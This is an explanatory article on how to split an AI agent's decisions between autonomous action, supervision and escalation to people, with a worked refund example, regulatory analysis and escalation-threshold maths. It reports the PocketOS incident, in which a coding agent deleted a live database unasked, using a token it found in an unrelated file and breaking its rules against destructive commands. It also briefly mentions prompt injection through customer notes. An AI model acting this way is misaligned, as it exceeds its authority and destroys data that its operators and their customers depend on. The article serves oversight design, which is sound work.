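# Dividing an AI agent's decisions between autonomous handling, escalation to people and supervision of outcomes

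## Three ways to oversee a decision, and why one workflow uses all of them

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as looking up records, sending messages, moving money and editing files. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts it with an ordinary computer process, which executes a prewritten program. A programmer can read such a program before it runs, but an agent works out what to do while it runs, so people have to do part of the checking during or after the work.

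That checking, together with the power to correct or stop the agent, is called human oversight. It takes time, and an agent that processes claims, refills prescriptions or writes software can make far more decisions than the people around it can check. Designers therefore have to choose which decisions people check, and when.

An *autonomous decision* is one the agent makes and carries out with no person looking at the individual case. An *escalated decision* is one the agent hands to a person, the *reviewer*, who decides before anything happens. A *supervised decision* is one the agent carries out at once, while people watch or sample the results and can interrupt or reverse the decision.

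You can tell the three apart by what happens when the responsible person is away for an afternoon. Escalated cases wait. Supervised decisions continue, but mistakes the person would have caught go uncorrected. Autonomous decisions are unaffected.

A sensible organisation also checks some of the decisions it leaves to the agent, which can make autonomous decisions look supervised. It may draw an *audit sample*, a batch of finished decisions for a person to review. A decision is supervised if the reviewer can still reverse it, for example by recalling the payment or stopping the parcel, and is responsible for doing so. If the review comes too late to help the customer and serves only to improve how the agent handles future cases, the decision was autonomous.

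### One agent, several kinds of oversight

These categories describe individual decisions, and a single machine can need all three, so asking how much autonomy it has overall isn't useful. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for any driver to step in. The lane change is an escalated decision, the route a supervised one and the braking an autonomous one, although the driver may have adjusted the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

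The decisions of an agent that handles a shop's refunds can be divided in the same way. It can read the order history on its own. It might pay the refund immediately, while staff check the day's payments for anything unusual. If it suspects fraud and proposes closing the customer's account, a person should probably decide. Two cases at the same step can also need different treatment. A refund for an unworn shirt sent back within the week is an easier decision than one for a parcel that the courier recorded as delivered but the customer never saw.

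Commercial products already work like this. A companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers in Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it runs in a "watch mode" that requires the user's active supervision. It declines some high-risk operations altogether, which shows that a designer can also keep a decision away from the agent entirely.

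Practitioners divide decisions less formally. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one interviewee from the energy industry wholeheartedly supported human approval for the industry but added that some elements could run with a person only overseeing them.

### From levels of automation to humans in the loop

Engineers were grading the division of work between people and machines long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, including their manipulators and sensors, for tasks such as search and object recovery. They focused particularly on supervisory control, in which a computer handles part of the work and an operator directs and monitors it.

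Their best-known contribution is a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists options, then narrows them down, then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. From level 8 it reports less and less, until at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

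Levels 1 to 5 leave the decision with a person. An escalated case can arrive in any of those forms, from a bare file to a finished proposal that needs only approval. Level 7 is a supervised decision, provided that somebody reads the report and can still undo the action. Level 6 is similar, except that the machine waits briefly before acting. Above level 7, decisions become increasingly autonomous.

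Baum and Laux point out that the most important step on the scale, from level 5 to level 6, looks like any other, even though it changes the kind of role the person has. At level 5 the person is a "gate" and nothing happens until they act, while at level 6 they are a "switch", able to redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A slow or absent reviewer therefore causes delay at level 5 but lets errors through at level 6, a difference that designers will miss if they treat the step as just another increment.

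A single level of automation is too coarse for a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The refund agent could be fully automated when it gathers the order history and works out whether the shop's policy covers the request, but operate at level 5 when it chooses the outcome. The model does not by itself separate an easy refund from a doubtful one at the same stage, and for an agent that handles thousands of cases, much of the gain comes from that separation.

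In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the levels-of-automation framework predicts human performance well enough to guide design, and doubt that it gives useful input for highly automated systems. Designers can still use the scale to describe how automated a step is, but the objection means that choosing "level 5" for a step is no evidence that the person at that step will catch mistakes.

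Most current writing uses three phrases instead of the numbers: human *in*, *on* and *out of* the loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "loop" to diagrams like Sheridan's, which show a literal circuit. Signals run from a sensor to a controller, instructions run back to a motor, and a human operator can form part of the circuit. Software that decides on a refund or a loan has no such circuit, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to each source of the information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three fields from which the term reached AI agents: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses become training data.

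In the commonest usage the phrases line up with the three kinds of decision. A human in the loop decides escalated cases, a human on the loop watches supervised ones, and autonomous decisions leave the human out of the loop. The match is loose, though, and anyone reading a product description or a policy should know where it slips:

- Older research on human factors draws the boundary much further in. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class supervisory control and monitoring as forms of out-of-the-loop performance. A person "on the loop" in today's sense is out of it in theirs.
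- *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies "human in the loop" to systems where the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively. Where a person keeps the final say throughout, it uses "AI in the loop" instead.
- Baum and Laux stretch "on the loop" to cover weekly audits and limits that people set beforehand and can revise. Much of that is oversight of autonomous decisions, in the terms used here.
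- *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends both phrases to the whole life of a system, from requirements and design to governance, so that a person may be "in the loop" without ever seeing a case.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that "human in the loop" is too vague to reassure anybody, and they compare its use in marketing to greenwashing. They have a point, particularly when the phrase describes an entire agent. By Baum and Laux's definition, a person is in the loop of a process only if the process cannot produce a decision without them. Suppose a refund agent escalates a tenth of its requests. A human is in the loop for that tenth but not for the workflow as a whole, because the agent decides the other nine tenths whether or not anyone is at work. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertisement that the agent has a "human in the loop".

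### Why one setting for everything fails

The cautious policy is to escalate every decision, but its first problem is volume. Bengio and colleagues write that as agents carry out longer chains of actions, people can no longer approve each one. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) makes a similar point about testing agents before release. It says full human review is valuable for sensitive decisions but becomes slow, expensive and inconsistent when applied to every transcript and every call an agent makes to a software tool.

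Hiring more reviewers would solve only part of this. Mitchell and colleagues, in a position paper that draws on decades of automation research, describe users who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The approval step can then remain in place without real scrutiny. Baum and Laux would still count a routine sign-off as a gate, since work can't proceed without it, but they distinguish holding that position from having the information, capacity and authority to use it effectively.

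A fresh and attentive reviewer does not guarantee an improvement either. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came on decision tasks and in cases where the AI was better than the person. This average covers many kinds of task, so it cannot settle what would happen with refunds, but it weakens the assumption that a human check can only help.

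The opposite policy, approving nothing, relies on testing the agent thoroughly enough beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this cannot work for agents, because they are so flexible that no tester can list every sequence of actions they might take. The possible failures Mitchell and colleagues name include silently deleted files, unauthorised payments and private data made public. Mistakes can also spread, because an agent that misreads the result of one step bases the next steps on that misreading. And a workforce that never handles cases loses the ability to take over. Here Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

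Supervising everything looks like a compromise, and it suits a good deal of routine work. In the three-month study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors reviewed records of students' conversations with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. A tutor can follow up on a poor answer, but money wired to a fraudster may be gone by the time anyone looks. Watching also uses the same limited attention as approving. Foster notes that one person may be able to follow a single agent in detail but not hundreds, and describes oversight as a problem of allocating attention, in which pausing to ask a person takes time and concentration, and going ahead alone risks an error that nobody can undo. The burden of asking and the risk of not asking both vary from decision to decision, so a single setting will be wrong for many of them.

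Some evidence suggests that people come to mix these forms of oversight when left to themselves. Bengio and colleagues report Anthropic's measurements of its agents in use, which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, relying less on approval and more on supervision. The measurements do not show whether users interrupt at the right moments.

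### A refund agent with numbers

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a day. The agent makes a mistake when it pays a refund the retailer doesn't owe or refuses one the retailer does owe. The requests fall into three groups, and the agent is much more reliable on some groups than on others.

| Group | Requests a day | Agent's true chance of being right | Provisional treatment |
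|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 99% | Autonomous |
| B | 2,000 | 93% | Supervised |
| C | 1,000 | 70% | Escalated |

Group A might consist of ordinary returns with a receipt, group B of items that arrived damaged, and group C of missing parcels and other disputes where the records conflict. A wrong decision costs the retailer $40. A human review takes six minutes and costs $4, whatever the reviewer concludes.

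The percentages are the true shares of decisions that would turn out right over many similar cases. A real retailer would have to estimate them, and the agent's confidence in a given case could be too high or too low. The division in the last column is only a starting point because it ranks the groups by accuracy alone, as though every mistake did the same $40 of damage and a reviewer were always free to take the next case.

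## Sorting decisions by consequence, reversibility and law

The retailer's provisional division covers only refund requests, but an agent that handles refunds can usually take other actions too, which may include emailing customers, closing accounts or editing its own settings. So the first design step is to grade the actions the agent can take, before considering confidence scores.

### Listing what the agent can do

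The list should come from the agent's tools and credentials, because these often allow far more than its job description suggests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) updated to version 1.5 in May, separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do with its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how freely it chooses among those things. An agent with strict instructions and a password that grants broad access has little autonomy but a large action-space, and the list has to cover all of that space.

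Some agents can take too many different actions to list them all. IMDA points out that an agent that operates a computer and a browser can do almost anything a person could do with them. The designer of such an agent has to list what it may do and block the rest.

Sorting decisions by tool name alone is too coarse, because paying $20 and paying $2,000 are different decisions that may use the same tool. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent Cloud that IMDA describes, can treat similar commands differently. An engineer can approve a command for fetching documentation once and let the agent reuse it, but CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a later command looks similar but also writes a file to the disk.

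### Grading each action

For each action, the designer then asks how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could undo it, how soon anyone would notice, who else would suffer, and whether someone entitled to authorize the agent to take the action has done so.

Designers should count harm over a day's work as well as per case, because an agent can make the same $40 mistake 500 times before the evening check, costing the retailer $20,000.

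Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on its effects. In IMDA's examples, an agent can easily move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to people outside the company. Changes to a record are also hard to reverse once they create an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

Whether a decision can be undone should be considered together with how soon someone would notice a mistake. If the retailer's bank lets it recall a payment for 24 hours, a daily check would catch a mistaken payment in time, but a weekly check could find it after the recall period had ended.

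Effects on other people matter because those people have usually had no say in delegating decisions to the agent. IMDA treats access to personal data and outside systems as making a failure worse, since a leak harms the people whose data it exposes and a flood of faulty requests can disrupt someone else's service.

An agent either has the authority to do something or does not, and authority is easy to confuse with ability. For example, an agent may hold a password that opens the payroll system even though nobody meant it to touch payroll. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

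Dayos, a business-software company based in Singapore, did a similar exercise before putting an agent in charge of its own IT help desk. According to IMDA's case study, the company scored each type of ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. It rated about 60% of tickets, including password resets and status inquiries, as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent resolves these with the employee who raised the ticket, and a reviewer audits a cross-section biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent works out the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software.

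Dayos reasons that mistakes in the first group do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That is true of a status inquiry but doubtful for a password reset. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but nobody can take back what the impostor read in the meantime. The user's confirmation doesn't help, since the impostor is the one confirming. Had Dayos considered how soon somebody would notice a mistake, it might have moved password resets to a stricter group. The case study gives the savings ($121,000 a year in licence fees) but no error rates, so it is hard to judge how well the sorting has worked.

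### From grades to fixed rules

The answers lead to one of four rules:

- The agent may always take an action that is within its authority and would do little harm if it went wrong.
- It may take an action under supervision if the harm would be moderate and staff would notice in time to undo it.
- It must always escalate an action that could do serious harm with no dependable way back.
- It may never take an action for which it has no authority or no need.

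Adding up the scores for consequence, reversibility and law would be a mistake, because a lack of authority rules an action out however harmless it is. Irreversibility matters only to the extent that the action could do harm. An email confirming that a parcel has arrived can't be unsent, but it could do so little harm that no retailer would pay a reviewer $4 to approve it.

Four of the refund agent's actions show how the grading works.

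| Action | Harm of a mistake | Can staff undo it? | When would they notice? | Others affected | Authority | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the order a customer asks about | Slight | Nothing to undo, unless data leaks | Seldom | The customer, if data leaks | Yes, for that order only | Always allowed |
| Paying a refund of up to $100 | About $40 | Usually, on the same day | At the evening check | Few | Yes, to the original card | Allowed but supervised |
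| Closing a customer's account | Lost custom, and lost access for the customer | Only in part | When the customer complains | The customer | Only to propose it | Always escalated |
| Changing its own refund limit | No fixed ceiling | The setting, but perhaps not the payments | Perhaps after large payments | Whoever relies on the limit | No | Never allowed |

The rule for small refunds is a default that can change with the agent's reliability, as it does for groups A and C. The other three rules stay the same however accurate the agent becomes. Because small refunds add up, the retailer would also want to cap their daily total a little above a normal day's payments.

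A rule given to the agent only as an instruction is weak, because the agent may misread or lose track of it. IMDA recommends that organisations enforce limits in the surrounding software where they can. One of its examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent can use and the most it can transfer. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The retailer could use a simpler control by having the payment service reject any refund above $100 that comes from the agent and keeping the limit in a system the agent can't write to.

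The list of actions will still have gaps. For these, IMDA recommends denial by default, meaning the software blocks any action that has no approval policy. The software also blocks actions that need approval when no reviewer can be reached.

### Where the Singapore guidance places checkpoints

IMDA asks organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's next action, and suggests four kinds. The first is for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law. The second is for irreversible actions, and the third is for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add the fourth kind themselves, for instance by requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

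A designer can set most of these checkpoints in advance from the grades. Catching unusual behaviour requires monitoring the agent as it runs, because circumstances can make a normally acceptable action suspect.

The retailer's $100 limit is consistent with IMDA's framework, which describes an arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. The framework also lists making payments as an example of an irreversible action. Taken literally, that would send every refund to a reviewer, but the framework offers its checkpoints as suggestions.

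In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues also call for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. They count monitoring and batch review of decisions as oversight too, so a checkpoint doesn't always require approval beforehand. They want people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent through controls it can't tamper with. Whoever controls the agent's environment should be able to halt the agent and undo its effects.

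Because of that last requirement, designers can also change an action's grade by building a way to undo it. Bengio and colleagues cite Google Cloud's proposal for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse each bundle as a unit. The retailer could similarly split account closure into two steps. The agent would place a two-day suspension that staff could easily lift on a suspicious account, and a person would decide whether to close it. A suspension still hurts an innocent customer who needs to place an order, so it would need supervision and a quick route for complaints.

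Neither document is binding. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the companion report relies heavily on what developers have published about their own products. The agreement between the two documents is good evidence of what practitioners consider sensible, but weaker evidence that checkpoints in these places prevent harm, which neither measures.

### Why a confident agent must still escalate

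If the retailer let the agent close an account whenever it reported 99.9% confidence that the customer was a fraudster, the retailer would be relying on a figure that nobody can verify without a great many cases. Suppose reviewers have checked 300 closures the agent proposed and found every one correct. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, 300 correct cases therefore rule out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

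If a wrongful closure costs the retailer $2,000 in lost business and complaints, a 1% error rate costs an average of $20 per closure, five times the price of a review. An error rate of 0.1% would cost only $2 per closure, less than a review, but the retailer would need about 3,000 closures without a mistake to establish that the rate was that low. This also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and fraudsters change their methods. Companies gather evidence most slowly about rare actions, which include many of the most serious ones.

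An agent's authority to make a decision also doesn't depend on how confident it is. A shop assistant may be right that a customer is cheating and still lack the authority to ban them. Similarly, the agent might correctly calculate that a higher refund limit would please customers and save time. The retailer would still want to set the limit itself, because the limit is there to contain the damage when the agent's judgement is wrong.

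### Harmless steps in a harmful chain

Some actions look harmless because their effects come later. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which later steps use to order far too much or too little stock.

Raising the refund limit is dangerous in the same way. Changing it from $100 to $10,000 moves no money and takes a second to reverse, so a designer who looked only at the immediate effect would probably allow it. The next refund could then be a hundred times larger than the retailer thought possible.

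A customer could start such a chain on purpose. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read. If the order record includes a note from the customer, the attack can get in when the agent reads the order, even though that is the safest action in the table. For security reviews, IMDA suggests taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through a workflow. In practice, the designer asks what the agent could do next with the result of each action, and breaks the chain wherever that is easiest. The retailer can let the agent read orders freely, provided the agent cannot change the limit.

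### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the incident to 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while the data was still missing.

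The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. By Crane's account, nobody asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway the delete command. The volume held live customer data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

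Crane writes that the volume's backups were lost with it, and that the most recent copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April.

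The deletion would have failed nearly every question in the grading. It could shut down the company's service, it harmed rental firms that had no part in the decision, and nobody had authorised it. People noticed quickly enough for Crane to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then the customer could not undo it. According to Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, someone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent directly by software, as the agent's was, took effect at once and gave the customer no way to undo it.

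PocketOS had not graded the deletion because it didn't know the agent could carry it out. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says the company would never have stored the token if it had known it could also delete volumes. The list of actions therefore has to start from credentials, because a list based on the agent's tasks would have included "fix the staging environment" and missed "delete the live database".

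Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how avoidable this was. Crane writes that customers could not restrict Railway's tokens by operation or environment. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. On either account, the token gave the agent much more power than the work required.

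The chain also began with the agent reading a file, a step that many designers would allow without approval. CodeBuddy's default settings, for instance, allow it, which is reasonable for most files. But the file at PocketOS contained a key, and reading it turned a problem in a test environment into a threat to the whole business.

Written rules did not prevent the deletion. Crane says the agent had instructions from both Cursor and the project to avoid destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This response shows that an agent can restate a rule perfectly after breaking it, but it is weak evidence about the cause, since IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions.

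Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software. Crane also wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. The delay makes deletion a supervised decision, which protects only customers who notice within two days. Confirmation would escalate the decision to the owner, which is safer for a live database, provided the request makes clear what the agent is about to delete.

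### What the law reserves for people

The law requires a person to be involved in some decisions, however the designer grades them. Laws differ on whether that person must act before the decision is made or can intervene afterwards.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result.

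The Court of Justice of the European Union read Article 22 broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise be left with a gap in their legal protection, because the lender often can't explain a score that another company calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

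The case involved two companies, and it is less certain how far the ruling applies within one company. Even so, having a person make the final decision after the agent may not satisfy Article 22. If that person nearly always follows the agent's fraud score, a court may decide that the score was the real decision.

Article 22 protects each person affected, so checking a sample of decisions later does not satisfy it. If no exception applies, a human must take a real part in the decision before it takes effect. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the agent can act first, as long as anyone affected can reach a human with the power to change the outcome. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

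The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR in February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means without relying on one of the article's three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules still cover decisions that receive only token human approval.

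For most decisions, UK law allows human involvement to wait until after the decision is made. General monitoring is still not enough, because each person must be able to have their own case reconsidered.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Bengio and colleagues quote it, this includes being able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system.

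Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed it. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 14 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated that month.

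Of the laws discussed here, Article 14 leaves the most room for supervised decisions. It generally requires that people can step in (a "switch", in Baum and Laux's terms), but not that they approve each case (a "gate"). Monitoring has to be timely, because an audit months later would be too late for anyone to override a decision. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

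California's SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must determine medical necessity after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

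This rule makes every denial an escalated decision by law, even if the software is more accurate than the physicians. Insurers must also review the software's performance periodically, but that review cannot replace the physician's decision. The ban does not mention approvals, so an insurer has a reasonable argument for letting software approve straightforward requests and sending the rest to a clinician.

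Likewise, paying a refund rarely raises a problem under Article 22, but refusing one might. If the retailer owes the money, a refusal denies the customer something the contract of sale entitles them to, which could count as a legal effect. The provisional division lets the refund agent refuse requests in group A without human review. For EU customers, the retailer would probably have to rely on the contract exception and give everyone the agent turns down a way to reach a person who can reverse the refusal. Account closures need more care still, because European data protection authorities give the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. Having a person decide every closure is therefore the safer choice in law as well as in cost.

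## Deciding when the agent should escalate

Fixed rules cover account closures and changes to the refund limit, but not the small refunds that make up the retailer's 10,000 requests a day. The agent may decide these itself or pass them to a reviewer, so the retailer needs an *escalation threshold*, a minimum estimated probability that the agent is right. The agent must pass any case below that threshold to a reviewer.

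### Weighing a review against a mistake

Let c_l be the cost of a review (l for labour), c_w the cost of a wrong decision, and p the probability that the agent decides a case correctly. Assume for the moment that reviewers never make mistakes and that one is always free. Escalating a case then costs c_l. Leaving it to the agent costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, or (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalation is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

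p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

For the retailer, the threshold is 1 − 4/40 = 0.90. At 90% accuracy, the agent makes one mistake in every ten cases, and that mistake costs as much as reviewing all ten.

| Policy | Cost of reviews a day | Mistakes a day | Cost of mistakes a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | $0 | 510 | $20,400 | $20,400 |
| Escalate C | $4,000 | 210 | $8,400 | $12,400 |
| Escalate B and C | $12,000 | 70 | $2,800 | $14,800 |
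| Escalate everything | $40,000 | 0 | $0 | $40,000 |

Only group C, at 70%, falls below the threshold, and escalating it alone is the cheapest of these policies. Escalating group B as well would prevent 140 mistakes costing $5,600, but the reviews would cost $8,000. Escalating everything eliminates mistakes but costs almost twice as much as having no reviewers.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it should change with the stakes. If a mistake cost $8, the threshold would be 0.50. If a wrongful account closure cost $2,000, it would be 0.998, and the retailer has too few closures to verify that the agent is that accurate. Being able to undo mistakes lowers the threshold. If the evening check recovered half the money on average, a mistake would cost $20 and the threshold would fall to 0.80, leaving aside the cost of the check. This is one reason to supervise group B,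 where the agent is too accurate to justify reviewing its decisions beforehand but still makes 140 mistakes a day.

A group's average accuracy can also hide cases that deserve a review. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 requests in group B come with a clear photograph of the damage, and the agent gets 98% of those right but only 78% of the other 500. The group's average is still 93%, but escalating the 500 would save $2,400 a day.

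The rule is much older than AI agents. C. K. Chow of IBM derived it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) as the optimal way for a pattern-recognition system to decide when to decline a case, which is now called the *reject option*. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same reasoning to agents built on language models, where escalating costs c_l and an error costs c_w. They prove that 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's estimates of its own accuracy are correct.

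A threshold on confidence works best for ambiguous cases, where the evidence is mixed. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) treats novel cases separately, because a system may be confident about something unlike anything in its training data. A decision tree, for instance, learns only what separates one category from another, so it cannot detect novel cases. If the retailer started selling gift cards last week, the agent should probably escalate gift-card refunds for a while, however confident it is.

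### When reviewers make mistakes too

If reviewers are wrong with probability r, escalating a case costs c_l + r × c_w. It then pays only when the fall in the error rate, multiplied by c_w, exceeds the price of the review:

(1 − p − r) × c_w > c_l.

The agent is wrong on 30% of group C cases, which costs the retailer $12,000 a day if it decides alone. If reviewers are wrong on 5% of group C cases, escalation costs $6,000 a day, with $4,000 for reviews and $2,000 for the remaining mistakes. If reviewers are wrong on 20%, the two options cost the same. Above 20%, escalation costs more than letting the agent decide, even though a reviewer who is wrong 25% of the time is still more accurate than the agent. Escalating group B always loses money, because a review must reduce the error rate by ten percentage points to pay for itself, and even a perfect reviewer would reduce group B's by only seven.

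The retailer has to measure r on the cases that would reach reviewers. People who get 97% of all refund requests right may do much worse on missing parcels, because cases that are hard for the agent are often hard for others too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, found this pattern with a small coding model that could pass tasks to a larger one. The larger model failed 19% of all 257 tasks, but 44% of those the small model had failed.

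*Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, takes the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, presented it as a generalisation of the reject option, which in effect assumes that the reviewer does equally well on all cases. They imagine a model that screens for melanoma and is poor at detecting the unpigmented kind. Under the reject option, it would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its doubts. Similarly, if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers, so they support the logic of the method more than its value in a clinic.

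Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that when only accuracy matters, the best policy defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding a charge for each referral gives the retailer's rule for fallible reviewers. They also showed how to train the model and the deferral rule together, by treating "pass to the expert" as one more answer the model can give and rewarding that answer on training cases the expert got right.

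Training a model to work with an expert helps when the model can't be good at everything. In Mozannar and Sontag's illustration, the expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, and the model is too simple to learn both. Training the model by itself to fit both groups makes it do badly on each, but training it to work with the expert lets it leave the larger group to the expert and master the smaller one.

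A retailer that builds its agent on another company's language model usually can't retrain the model this way. But the retailer can have reviewers decide a sample of every kind of request, including those the agent normally handles, and use the results to estimate whether the agent or a reviewer is more likely to be right on each kind.

### What an overconfident agent costs

Suppose the agent rates its chance of being right on group C at 92% when the true figure is 70%. Every group is now above the threshold, so the agent escalates nothing, and the retailer's daily cost rises by $8,000, from $12,400 to $20,400. Reviewers can't notice the problem because they see no group C cases.

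Auditing 50 finished group C cases would expose the problem. If the agent's rating were correct, about 46 would be right. The true number would be around 35, and that gap is too large to blame on chance. At the ordinary price per review, the audit would cost $200.

How much overconfidence costs depends on the true probability that the agent is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent which overstates every probability by the same amount behaves as if the threshold were lower by that amount. If the retailer's agent always added five points, it would escalate only below 85%. A case at 87% would then go unreviewed, but the average loss would be only $1.20, the difference between the $5.20 expected cost of a mistake and the $4 cost of a review. Shaikh proves that, for a single decision at the break-even threshold, the average loss per case is at most the cost of an error multiplied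 by the average gap between estimated and true probability. For group C that limit is $40 × 0.22, or $8.80 a case, and the actual loss is $8. Shaikh concludes that better estimates are worth more than a cleverer decision rule.

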